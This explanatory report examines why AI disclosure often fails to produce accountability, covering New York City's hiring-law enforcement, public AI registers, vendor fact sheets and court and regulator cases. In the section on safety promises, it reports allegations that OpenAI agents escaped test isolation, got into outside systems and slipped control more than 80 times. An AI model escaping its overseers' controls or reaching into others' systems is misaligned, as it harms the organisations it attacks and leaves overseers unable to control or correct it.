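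City officials had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which conducts bias audits and produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

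The 17 problems are potential violations, and the city might have cleared some of them after a full investigation. Still, the difference between one and 17 suggests that officials were not looking closely. They had a formal workbook for assessing cases but did not use it, and they did not consult the city's technology office.

Officials took the names of the 32 companies they reviewed from Cornell University and American Civil Liberties Union publications that listed employers with published audits. Their review therefore covered employers that had made some effort to comply and left out those that had published nothing.

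The department mainly relied on complaints to find other violations, but few people complained. Applicants who receive no notice may not know that a tool was involved, so they wouldn't know to complain. Those who did try to complain might not have reached the department. When the state's auditors made test calls to 311, the city's telephone line for public services, 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

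The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. The first defence is weak, because null compliance makes such evidence very hard to find from outside. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised clearer instructions for complaints, better records and more thorough reviews of bias audits. But it declined to study why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate fully all the potential problems the state had identified.

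Since then, the department has gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's note from November, reports that the department also has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The firm lists algorithmic decisions among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, an October report on a council hearing, Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. The council has also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, under the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026).

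More staff could help the department review published audits properly, but it is harder to find the employers that should have published one and did not. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the state's auditors found that it had this power and rarely used it. WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. If the department used subpoenas to ask employers how much weight they give a tool's score, it could begin to establish which of them the law covers.

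## What do government AI registers and vendor fact sheets leave out?

New York's consumer protection department struggled to enforce the hiring law partly because nobody had a list of the employers the law covered. Many governments have no full list of their own AI systems either, and some have begun to publish registers. The argument for registers is that people can ask only about systems they know exist. Amsterdam's elected council members, for example, could not ask about Smart Check until they had heard of it.

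*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) cites a survey of 36 countries by the OECD, a group of mostly rich nations. In 35 of them, at least one area of government used AI. Only three reported a compulsory list of uses, and another ten had a voluntary one.

### An entry in Canada's register

Canada published its first federal AI register on 28 November 2025. According to Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025), the register covers more than 400 systems at 42 institutions but excludes AI inside low-risk commercial products, such as spell checkers. Officials compiled it from records the government already had, including impact assessments, answers to parliamentary questions and access-to-information requests. Government of Canada (2025) calls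 it a "minimum viable product" and warns that some entries are incomplete.

Each entry is a row in a data file, with the same details in English and French.

| Field | What officials enter | What a reader may still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier and name | A number and the department's name for the system | Do outsiders know this system by another name? |
| Institution | The department or agency responsible | Who there answers for it? |
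| Description and capabilities | Its purpose, and a technique such as "machine learning" | How often is it wrong? |
| Primary users | Employees, the public or both | Whose cases do the employees handle? |
| Developer and vendor | Whether the department built it or bought it, and from whom | What did the vendor disclose? |
| Status and date | In development, in production or retired | If it is retired, why? |
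| Data sources | Kinds of record or document | Which details about a person count? |
| Personal information | Whether the system uses any, and from which official collections | How does that information affect the result? |
| Notification | Whether users are told about the system | Do the people it assesses find out too? |
| Results | What the department expects to gain | Did it gain that? |

Fuzzy Search, a Canada Border Services Agency system that flags high-risk travellers and goods, draws on 28 official collections of personal information, more than any other system in the register. A traveller's lawyer could learn from its entry that the tool exists, which agency runs it and what sort of records it searches, but not whether an officer has to act on a flag.

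The agency may have good reasons to keep some details of a border tool secret, but it need not keep everything secret. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, the law professor Scassa notes that the Dutch register has 13 entries related to policing, including facial recognition and predictive policing. Scassa also wants Canada's entries to link to any published impact assessment, show where in the process a person oversees the system, and make it easy to find evidence of how well the system works, such as whether it has reduced a backlog or generated complaints.

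The government has promised to provide some of this information. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*, the register is to cover how departments trained their models, how they measure success, and what they do about quality and bias. A second version is due by the end of 2026, and in June officials reported that a draft was on schedule.

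### What 409 entries rarely mention

For *Bureaucratic Silences*, four researchers analysed all 409 entries. They counted the users, vendors and stages of development, then coded the written descriptions under three headings: the algorithm, including its data and uncertainty; the organisation around it, including its resources, staff training and legal duties; and human discretion, meaning the expertise, values and rules of thumb that staff bring to a case. One researcher coded the descriptions first, and all four then discussed the coding until they agreed. They did not measure how often people coding separately would have agreed, so the findings from the coding depend more on interpretation than the counts do.

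About 86% of the systems are for government employees, but they can also affect people who never operate them. One system highlights "essential details" for officers who review applications connected with hiring foreign workers. If it misses a detail, the employer and the worker may suffer the consequences.

Officials sometimes stated that a person makes the final decision, but they rarely explained how that person should weigh the system's output against other evidence, or how staff learn to interpret results or recognise failures. Some officials acknowledged uncertainty by calling a system a pilot or an experiment. Others did not mention uncertainty, and some emphasised accuracy and reliability even for tasks where mistakes are likely, such as checking identity documents.

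Much of this information is missing because the form has no field for staff training or human review, and because officials wrote the underlying records for other purposes. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that departments neglect these matters. The researchers studied the entries, not the systems in use, so they could not tell whether an office that recorded no training had trained its staff, or how well.

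Their main argument still holds despite this objection, because they are criticising the choice of fields. If a form asks what a tool can do and what benefits it should bring, officials will describe it as office equipment. Readers may then not realise that it contributes to decisions people could contest.

### How American entries change between years

Canada has published only one version of its register, but the US government has released several. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) compared the 2023, 2024 and 2025 versions in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*. A palimpsest is a manuscript scraped clean and written over, with traces of the old text remaining.

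The inventory grew from 710 entries to 2,133 and then 3,611, while the number of fields rose from 10 to 62 and then fell to 36. Because entries had no permanent identifier, the researchers matched them by title or number where they could, used software to find other possible matches, and checked the most likely ones by hand. They linked 1,332 uses of AI between 2024 and 2025, but only 150 across all three years. They may have missed uses that an agency had renamed or split up.

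Some information disappeared because the government stopped asking for it. The 2024 form included a question about whether a system could act without direct human involvement in ways that might significantly affect people's rights or safety. More than 60% of the answers were "no". The government dropped the question from the 2025 form. It also moved common commercial products to a separate file, in which each agency reports once whether it uses them for a given task. Of the 45 agencies in that file, 37 named Microsoft Copilot, but none had to describe the data or oversight for any particular use.

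Changing the categories had a similar effect. In 2024 agencies labelled some uses "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting". In 2025 a single "high-impact" category replaced both labels, and agencies had to answer questions about impact assessments, monitoring and appeals only for deployed systems in that category. Of the 272 linked uses that had one of the old labels, 228 became high-impact and 44 did not. Agencies classed 16 of those 44 as "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", which required a justification. They classed the other 28 as "not high-impact", which required none, and gave no justification for 18 of them.

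Some of these decisions may be correct, but the explanations are little help in judging them. The Justice Department used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries in the "presumed" category. In 2025, two of its offices each listed PATTERN, a tool that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, but only one classified it as high-impact.

Agencies also rewrote their answers. Hurricane Score is a Department of Homeland Security tool whose results can affect how strict a person's requirements are.

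| | 2024 entry | 2025 entry |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of error | False positives and bias | False positives |
| Demographic details used | Country of origin among them | Country of origin no longer among them |
| Contesting a result | An established process | The law rules out an appeal |

The department did not explain these changes. It may have altered the tool, corrected mistakes in the first entry or described the same tool differently. Someone who read only the 2025 entry would not know about the changes.

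Whether an entry gained or lost detail depended more on the agency than on the system. Of 548 linked uses whose agencies had to describe the data in both years, 140 gained a description and 46 lost one. The Justice Department accounted for 105 of the gains and the Department of Veterans Affairs for 34 of the losses. In 2024, Veterans Affairs listed in detail the medical and social information behind its Care Assessment Needs Score, but in 2025 it left the field blank. Late paperwork may be at least part of the reason. After a deadline in April 2026, the department completed its separate risk management answers for most uses and moved the rest to categories that did not require them.

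An answer can therefore disappear because the government dropped the question, an agency reclassified the use, staff left the field blank or the system changed. Only the last is a change in what the government does with AI, but all four look the same in the latest inventory. Das and colleagues had to compare several years' forms and instructions to tell them apart, and they still had only the agencies' own accounts of their systems.

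### Long forms and short forms

Das and Guha compared 8,368 records from national registers and international collections covering 72 countries, and sorted their contents into 23 common fields. Every list named the system and the organisation responsible, and most included a description and a stage of development. Far fewer included the information a person would need to object. Only the Dutch and American lists had a field for risks, and only the French and Dutch lists had one for the system's legal basis. Only the US inventory had a field for appeals.

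Neither the number of fields in a register nor its completion rate is a good measure of openness by itself. The US inventory covered 21 of the 23 fields, but on average agencies had completed only 54.9% of the answers. Argentina's covered five fields and Singapore's eight, and both were 100% complete. Some of the US blanks may belong to entries that were not required to answer, but a government could also raise its completion rate by asking for less.

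Two lists for the same country may also contain different systems. The Dutch national register had 1,507 records and Public Sector Tech Watch, a European collection, had 168 from the Netherlands, but Das and Guha could confirm only nine matches. The overlap was much greater in Norway, where 48 of the European collection's 65 records were also in the national list. Differences in naming and language probably hid some matches, so the real overlap may be larger. Even so, the number of entries in a register is not a reliable count of the AI systems a government uses.

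### When the vendor has the facts

Outside vendors developed 38% of the systems in Canada's register, and Microsoft alone supplied 46. When a department buys a system, much of what it can record comes from the seller. Kuehnert and colleagues cite earlier research, based on open-records requests to 42 US agencies, which found that the agencies consistently lacked basic facts about their algorithms, such as the training data or inputs.

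The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments formed in 2023, wrote a fact sheet with 23 open-ended questions to get this information from vendors before a purchase. The coalition publishes completed sheets in a searchable list, though it restricts access to some. Kuehnert and colleagues analysed the 39 sheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025 and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers independently scored the answers as minimal, partial or substantive, using criteria from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, and then resolved any disagreements.

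Buyers could often tell what a product was for. Sixteen of the 39 sheets received the top score for describing intended uses and limits. Training data was much harder to assess, and 22 sheets received the lowest score for describing it. One vendor wrote that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods", and another mentioned "tens of thousands of images". Ten vendors gave partial answers. For example, they said they had used past project files from municipal permit offices, but rarely named the municipalities. A city could not tell from this whether the data resembled its own cases.

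The fact sheets were equally unclear about performance. Twenty-one had no results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure without giving a number. Another vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". A buyer can't interpret that figure without knowing what the vendor tested and how it judged a response to be accurate. Some vendors instead reported business benefits, such as a 70 to 90% reduction in the time needed to write a report. That may matter to a busy office, but it doesn't measure the quality of the reports.

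The interviews help explain these gaps. Vendors saw the published sheets as a chance to find customers, but they also feared that competitors would read them, which gave them a reason to write less. One vendor called its methods "our edge". Even information that a vendor gives a government privately may become public under freedom-of-information law.

Some vendors could not have answered fully because they had built their products on other companies' general-purpose models and did not know what data those companies had used. Those companies disclose little about their data, so a resident's question may pass from the city to the vendor and then to the model's developer without anyone answering it.

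Kuehnert and colleagues scored how much information the vendor fact sheets contained, but did not test whether it was true or whether the products worked. They also judged the answers as experts, so a procurement officer might learn even less. They advise governments not to rely on the sheets for a technical evaluation, which would need independent audits or trials of the product, but they still think the sheets are useful for starting a conversation. For example, when a vendor writes that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process", an official can ask what the reviewers do.

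### Systems that nobody reports

A register is also only as complete as the agencies' knowledge of their own tools. In a follow-up audit of New York City's own use of AI, published on 27 August 2026, the New York State Comptroller found that the city still had no complete inventory of its agencies' AI. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city relied on agencies to declare their own tools and that some risk assessments were voluntary. This audit is separate from the comptroller's earlier one on the hiring law.

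The city had partly carried out all three recommendations from a 2023 audit, according to Smart Cities Dive. It had not yet set requirements for approving tools or finished its procedures for monitoring accuracy and bias. City officials replied that their latest annual report listed a record number of algorithmic tools. The record number is some progress, but without a complete inventory, nobody knows what share of the city's tools the report covers.

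Self-reporting can fail even when nobody means to hide anything, as an example from the 2023 audit shows. The Department of Buildings told auditors that it had no AI policies because it did not use AI. But the local newspaper Forum reported that the department let inspectors use AI to look for defects in building facades, in addition to any hands-on inspection the rules required. Inspectors did not have to report using it, so the department could have left the tools off a register while sincerely believing its entry was complete.

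The city council has since ordered the creation of an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to examine agencies' tools and set up a process for public complaints. The office was due by June 2026. In the summer, City Hall said the budget included six positions for the office, but it had announced nothing more about the office's work.

*Bureaucratic Silences* found no entry in Canada's register under the name Chinook, a tool the immigration department uses to process applications for visas and for study and work permits. Officials may have left it out deliberately, listed it under another name or decided that it did not count as AI. Critics had still raised concerns about Chinook, so people can learn of a system without a register. But anyone who searched the register for "Chinook" might wrongly conclude that the department had stopped using it.

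### Whether an entry has changed a system

None of these studies of registers and fact sheets reports a case in which an entry led someone to challenge, correct or withdraw a system. This is weak evidence that it never happens, because the researchers mostly studied the documents and would not have seen what a lawyer or journalist did after reading one. In the closest case, the Department of Homeland Security retired Hurricane Score and three other uses in a July 2026 update to its inventory, but Das and colleagues do not give the reason, so there is no basis for crediting the inventory.

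Canadian officials compiled their register partly from parliamentary questions and access-to-information requests, so some systems may be listed because someone already knew enough to ask about them.

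## What can courts and regulators do with these documents?

Someone who learns from a register or a notice that a system exists still has no remedy until a court or regulator finds that somebody broke the law. A document may contain the evidence a claimant needs to prove a wrong such as discrimination. Where the law requires an assessment, failing to do one or doing it poorly may itself be unlawful.

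### Three claims that stall

Selbst shows how legal claims in the United States fail for lack of information, using three examples: a discriminatory hiring tool, an unexplained loan refusal and an unsafe medical AI.

A rejected job applicant can sue under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, even if nobody meant the hiring tool to discriminate. The applicant must first show that the tool disadvantages a protected group, and a published impact ratio may help with that. The employer can reply that the tool serves a genuine business need. The applicant must then show that the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative. The claim is likely to stall here because outsiders rarely know what the alternatives were. If the only known alternative is traditional interviewing, and the tool is fairer than that, the employer will probably win. A different target variable might have made the tool fairer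 still, but to show this, the applicant would need a record of what the developers tried and rejected. An impact assessment with open-ended questions could supply that record.

Even then the applicant might lose. Courts have never settled what "refuses" means, and Selbst expects them to hesitate to find that an employer discriminated when its tool improved on what it used before. The law also discourages testing, because an employer that tests five targets and records that it rejected the fairest has created the applicant's best evidence, while one that tests nothing can say it never refused anything. This is a good reason to require employers to test as well as keep records.

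American lenders must give a refused applicant the main reasons for the refusal, so a claimant has to prove that the lender gave none or gave inadequate ones. But a lender can give honest reasons that are of little use. Suppose an applicant scores 600 and needs 620. A short credit history lowered the score by 40 points and a high card balance lowered it by 25. The history is the larger factor, but only time can improve it, whereas paying off the card would be enough to get the loan. Selbst argues that the lender could reasonably report either factor, depending on what the explanation is for. To judge whether an explanation is adequate, the applicant or a regulator would need to know how the lender chooses which factors to report. An impact assessment could record this. Without an adequate explanation, the applicant may not know whether there are grounds for another claim, such as discrimination.

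Suppose competent doctors should always detect a certain cancer but in practice miss it in 20% of patients who have it. Of 1,000 patients with the disease, 200 go undiagnosed, and each has a claim for negligence. The hospital then adopts a tool that misses only 15%, but nobody can tell which cases it is likely to get wrong. Because 50 more patients are diagnosed correctly, a court would be unlikely to find the hospital negligent for using the tool, so the remaining 150 probably have no claim against the hospital. They could try suing the manufacturer, but they would have to prove that the tool was defective, and a tool with a known error rate of 15% is working as expected when it misses 15% of cases.

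A model card with separate results for different groups could revive the negligence claim. A tool might miss 15% of cases overall but 60% among patients with a second illness, and a doctor who knew that would have little excuse for relying on it for those patients. Selbst notes that medicine may be better placed than other fields to produce such evidence, because the US Food and Drug Administration already examines medical devices before they go on sale.

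### What the police did not know about their software

In all three examples the claimant has to find the evidence. British law puts more of that work on public bodies, as Edward Bridges's case against South Wales Police shows. He sued over their use of live facial recognition in Cardiff. The system scanned everyone who passed, compared each face with a watchlist, and deleted the data almost immediately if there was no match. A lower court ruled for the police, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision on three of five grounds in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020).

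The police had written a data protection impact assessment, and the judges thought some of the criticism of it was unfair. The police had explained how the system worked and acknowledged that people might find it intrusive and that the right to private life was relevant. But they assumed that they were respecting that right, and the judges held that they were not, because individual officers had too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The police had therefore not properly assessed the risks to people's rights or planned how to deal with them.

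The police had cited a passage from the assessment as evidence of limits on where they could use the cameras. The passage described the kinds of event where they had already used them, from concerts to sports matches. The judges replied that this was only a description and did not restrict future use. Even an accurate account of what an organisation does may therefore not show that it is following any rule.

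Bridges also relied on the public sector equality duty, which requires public authorities to give "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. The complaint was that the police had never tried to find out whether the software was biased; nobody claimed to have proved that it was. The police had done a brief equality assessment in April 2017, concluded that there was nothing to investigate, and not repeated it. The lower court thought the lack of any evidence of bias answered the complaint. The Court of Appeal said this put "the cart before the horse", because the purpose of the duty is to stop an authority from overlooking such information.

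In their defence, the police offered a review of 290 alerts by an officer who saw no bias by sex or ethnicity. The first three rows of the table come from that review. The last two are hypothetical, because nobody knew how many men and women had walked past.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 188 | 102 |
| Correct alerts | 64 | 18 |
| False alerts | 124 (66% of alerts) | 84 (82% of alerts) |
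| False alerts as a share of passers-by, if 20,000 men and 20,000 women passed | 0.62% | 0.42% |
| The same, if 30,000 men and 10,000 women passed | 0.41% | 0.84% |

The 208 false alerts could mean that the software was more likely to misidentify men or more likely to misidentify women, depending on how many of each passed the cameras. The officer attributed many of the false alerts for women to two people on the watchlist with unusually generic faces. But the police could not provide the total numbers of men and women who passed, because the system had deleted the data to protect people's privacy. The judges accepted this, but said that someone still had to test the software for bias.

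A proper test would have needed the supplier's help. A manager at a subsidiary of NEC, the Japanese company that made the software, told the court that the training data had roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities. NEC would not release the exact make-up because it was commercially sensitive. An expert witness for Bridges, the computer scientist Anil Jain, replied that those assurances were not enough to rule out bias. The judges declined to decide between the two witnesses. They said that NEC's secrecy might be understandable, but that the police could not delegate their duty to the supplier and had never checked the software themselves or through an independent expert. They also rejected the argument that human review was a sufficient safeguard, since people misidentify faces too.

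*Proving algorithmic discrimination* (Maxwell and Tomlinson, 2020) treats the Bridges case as a dispute about whether the government or the person affected should have to test for discrimination and prove it. Bridges could not have proved bias without NEC's data. The court made the police responsible for investigating bias, so their ignorance of the software counted against them.

The court declared that the police had acted unlawfully but did not ban facial recognition. The National Physical Laboratory later tested the software for South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police. Its 2023 report found no significant difference in false matches between ethnic groups at stricter settings, but more false matches for Black people at looser ones. The report was much more useful than the 2017 assessment. However, the equality duty applies only to public authorities and bodies that carry out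 public functions, so someone rejected by an ordinary company's hiring tool cannot rely on it.

### When a poor assessment is itself the breach

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content, every year. They must also do so before launching a feature that is likely to have a critical effect on those risks.

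In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to undress real people in photographs, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. On 26 January 2026, the European Commission announced formal proceedings in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*. It is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, and whether it submitted a separate risk report beforehand. The trade publication PPC Land notes that opening proceedings does not prejudge their outcome.

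Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published assessed Grok. Vergnolle concludes that X should have included the chatbot because its legal and technical ties to X make it either part of the platform or a related system, although X might argue that it is a separate service. If companies could decide which products their reports cover, they could avoid assessing a danger by leaving out the product that causes it. X did assess the general risk of child sexual abuse material, which it called a "highly adversarial area" but classed as a "low risk item" because it considered its controls adequate.

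The Commission has gone further in two other cases. In November 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how its recommendations can lead people through one video after another about sadness or body image (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). On 3 December it published a preliminary finding against Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram (European Commission, 2026, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*). Meta had identified the risk, but it remained largely unchanged through the company's first four annual reports. The Commission treats this as evidence that Meta failed to learn from experience. A single report could not have supported that criticism, so requiring a new one every year gives the regulator additional evidence.

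In these cases the Commission has to show that the company's assessment or safeguards were inadequate. It does not have to identify a particular victim and prove what caused the harm, as a claimant in an American court usually would. It can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. But TikTok and Meta can still contest the preliminary findings, and Vergnolle described the Grok proceedings as unfinished more than ten months after they began. A company may be able to replace its product before a thorough investigation is finished.

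### Safety promises as evidence

California's suit against OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face relies partly on what the company wrote about its own safety. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI repeatedly gave the public misleading assurances that it monitored its models well and tested them in secure environments. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, missed signs that its agents had already escaped.

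California is suing OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair competition, which under state law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It is not suing over an inadequate risk assessment. The company's assurances help the state argue that OpenAI told the public one thing and did another. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state also says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The state wants a court order to stop the alleged practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the unfair competition law.

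The state still has to prove these allegations, though OpenAI has acknowledged that its models got past the controls meant to isolate them. The two sides also disagree about access to evidence, with the state complaining that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. If an attorney general has trouble getting a company's records, an individual claimant is unlikely to do better.

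Suits like this could encourage companies to write vaguer promises. California's SB 53 reduces the danger a little by requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but the developers still choose the wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking this law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. Fortune reported that the model had reached the "high risk" level for cybersecurity, which the group said should have triggered extra safeguards against deceptive behaviour and sabotage. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this one could not. The company conceded that its framework was "ambiguous" on this point, and relied on a clarification in the system card it had published with the model. OpenAI had therefore written the rule, interpreted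 it and judged whether its own model met the condition.

### Secrets, lawyers and the right to sue

An American judge can order a company to show a document to the claimant's lawyers and experts in confidence, even if the company says the document contains trade secrets. But the claimant must usually first persuade the judge that the claim is plausible, which can be hard to do without the document. Selbst observes that even researchers often have to work out what companies are doing from vague public statements.

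Legal privilege is a separate obstacle. It protects confidential communications with a lawyer made to get legal advice, and a related American rule protects material a company prepares because it expects to be sued. A company worried about its hiring tool may therefore ask its lawyers to commission the bias test. The protection does not cover the underlying facts, so a claimant might still get the applicants' records and repeat the analysis. Reports with an ordinary business purpose may not be protected either. After a 2019 data breach at the bank Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security firm's report, even though the bank's lawyers had been involved, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report anyway. By the same reasoning, a company should find it harder to claim this protection for an assessment the law requires.

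Even a claimant who has the documents may lack standing, the right to bring the case, which in US federal courts requires a concrete injury. *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) concerned 8,185 people whose credit files wrongly contained an alert that they might be on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The credit bureau, TransUnion, had compared only first and last names. The US Supreme Court allowed 1,853 of them to seek damages because the company had sent their alerts to other businesses, but not the other 6,332, whose alerts had stayed in its files. A job applicant who knows that a model produced a biased score, but not whether any recruiter used it, could face a similar problem.

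Standing rules also affect groups that want to sue on the public's behalf. Days before California sued OpenAI, four non-profits sued five AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, under the same unfair competition law. As private claimants, the non-profits will have to show that the developers' conduct caused them to lose money or property, which the attorney general does not have to do. They also had less evidence of their own. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with examples of AI agents getting into other organisations' systems, taken mainly from news reports. SB 53 gives private groups even less power. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under it, so the Midas Project could publicise its accusation but could not enforce the law.

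Courts may also undervalue a small harm to a large number of people. In the facial recognition case, Bridges argued that the judges should weigh the intrusion on everyone who had walked past the cameras. The judges replied that the case was about two specific occasions and one claimant, and that the negligible effect on each person did not carry more weight because many people were affected. They accepted that a challenge to a general policy might call for a wider view. An impact assessment can take this wider view from the start, because it covers everyone the system is likely to affect.

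### Evidence that nobody kept

An organisation may want to explain an automated decision but be unable to do so. Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, points out that these decisions often come from a chain of models, data sources, software and people spread across several companies. EU law increasingly makes clear which company is accountable for the result, but that company may not have the technical evidence to explain the decision.

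Suppose a lender refuses someone a loan in March, and the person complains in September. The lender has saved the application and the answer, as companies' software often does. To reconstruct the decision, it may also need to know which version of the model was running, what instructions and background documents the software gave the model, what the pass mark was, and whether another program changed the answer afterwards. The lender may have set the pass mark, a software supplier may have written the instructions, and a third company may have replaced the model in June. Running the application through the current system would show only what the lender would decide now. If the system includes a language model, it might not give the same answer twice even without an update.

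A model card or system card would not help much, because it describes a model's general performance and contains nothing about this applicant. The lender needs a log of the individual decision, with version numbers and the settings used at the time. Once its delayed duties for high-risk systems begin, the EU's AI Act will require these systems to create logs automatically, and organisations that use them will have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The applicant waited about that long to complain, so a lender that kept logs only for the minimum period might already have deleted the relevant one.

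### A right to challenge the assessment

Claims about algorithms will often fail if each claimant has to obtain the documents, show a personal injury and win a dispute between experts. In *A relationship and not a thing*, Metcalf and colleagues describe the courts as both the main route to a remedy and the main obstacle. They propose giving the public procedural rights concerning how an organisation makes a decision when courts do not recognise the resulting harm.

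Their model is environmental law, which lets people go to court to challenge an agency's handling of an impact statement. This makes the regulator accountable to the public, as well as the developer accountable to the regulator, and the possibility of a lawsuit sets a minimum standard of care. Canada's visa-sorting system shows how this could work for an algorithm. An applicant would struggle to prove that the system caused a particular delay, or that the delay broke any law. But with a right to challenge the assessment, the applicant could argue that officials had failed to consider waiting times, which is much easier to show from the published answers.

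Metcalf and colleagues think this would work only if the public had standing, had access to the developer's documents and could contest the regulator's judgement. People would also have to recognise that they share a problem. Oduro, Moss and Metcalf (2022), in *Obligations to assess*, warn of a circular problem, in which an unrecognised group must win recognition before it can get justice. In Amsterdam, for example, officials did not check whether their welfare model was unfair to full-time parents. Those parents had no obvious way to discover that they had been treated alike, so they could hardly have organised a challenge.

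Legislatures in the United States can create a right to a proper assessment, but to have standing in federal court, a person must still show that the breach threatens a concrete interest of their own. State courts can apply looser standing rules. Even a successful challenge may only produce a better document. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that the National Environmental Policy Act forbids uninformed decisions but not unwise ones, and in 2025 it told judges to defer substantially to agencies about what an environmental impact statement should cover. A procedural right is still worth having if officials change a plan after studying its effects, or if the new document gives someone evidence for another claim, though neither is guaranteed.

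### Can the government force a company to describe its risks?

The proposal depends on laws that make companies write assessments. In the United States, such laws may violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it. A 2022 California law required online businesses to report on whether services that children were likely to use could expose children to harmful content, and to plan how to reduce that risk. NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, sued.

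In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, upheld a preliminary order blocking the reporting requirement. To write the report, a business would have to give its opinion on which content harms children and plan how to keep that content away from them, even if the content was lawful. The judges thought this would make companies act as censors for the state, and that California had less intrusive options, such as encouraging companies to offer voluntary filters.

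California replied that it was regulating the design of products and the use of children's data, and that the reports would go to the attorney general in confidence. The judges answered that speech is still compelled even when the government is the only audience. They also rejected the state's argument that the reports were commercial speech, which has less protection, because the reports required opinions that went well beyond a commercial transaction.

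Three weeks later, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the same court ruled against parts of another California law. The law made large social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. California described this as transparency about the companies' existing policies, but the judges thought it required companies to take positions on controversial subjects.

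In November 2025, while appeals continued, the Ninth Circuit temporarily blocked a law requiring companies to report the financial risks they face from climate change, but not one requiring them to report their greenhouse gas emissions. The court did not explain why it treated the laws differently, but the result fits a distinction between a company's view of a risk and a quantity it can measure.

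States can use that distinction to defend AI laws. New York City's impact ratio comes from a fixed formula, so it closely resembles an ordinary factual disclosure. A developer's statement that a model's risk is "low" is an opinion, but under SB 53 it concerns whether a product could cause a catastrophe with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. That question is less political than which lawful posts are bad for children, and the state has a strong interest in the answer.

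Selbst's open-ended questions about why a firm chose one design over another may be harder to defend than a table of error rates. A legislature could reduce the risk by asking which alternatives the firm tested and what the results were, rather than whether its choice was fair. Those answers would still give the rejected job applicant most of what a discrimination claim needs.

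## Why does disclosure often fail to hold anyone to account, and what would help?

Even if the courts let legislatures ask companies which designs they tested and rejected, the companies will still write the answers. Selbst thinks this is unavoidable. Only the people who built a system know which target variables they tried and why they dropped them, and a regulator who already knew enough to ask precise questions would have little need for an assessment. The questions therefore have to be open, which lets the companies decide what counts as a good answer.

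### How an open question becomes a form

Selbst expects companies' interest in avoiding liability and making a profit to shape those answers. Suppose a form asks which alternatives a team considered. An engineer drafts half a page on three target variables and how each affected different groups. The company's lawyer worries that a future claimant could use this as evidence, and suggests replacing it with one sentence saying that the team considered a range of options. The manager, who has a launch date to meet, likes the sentence because other teams can reuse it as a template. The sentence is true, but it leaves out what the alternatives were and how they affected different groups.

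The sociologist Lauren Edelman described a similar process in American employment law in *Working Law* (2016). After Congress banned discrimination at work, employers wrote equal-opportunity policies and set up complaints procedures. Judges gradually began to treat these as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law, often without asking whether they worked. If regulators accept a completed impact assessment as proof of care, companies will have little reason to do more.

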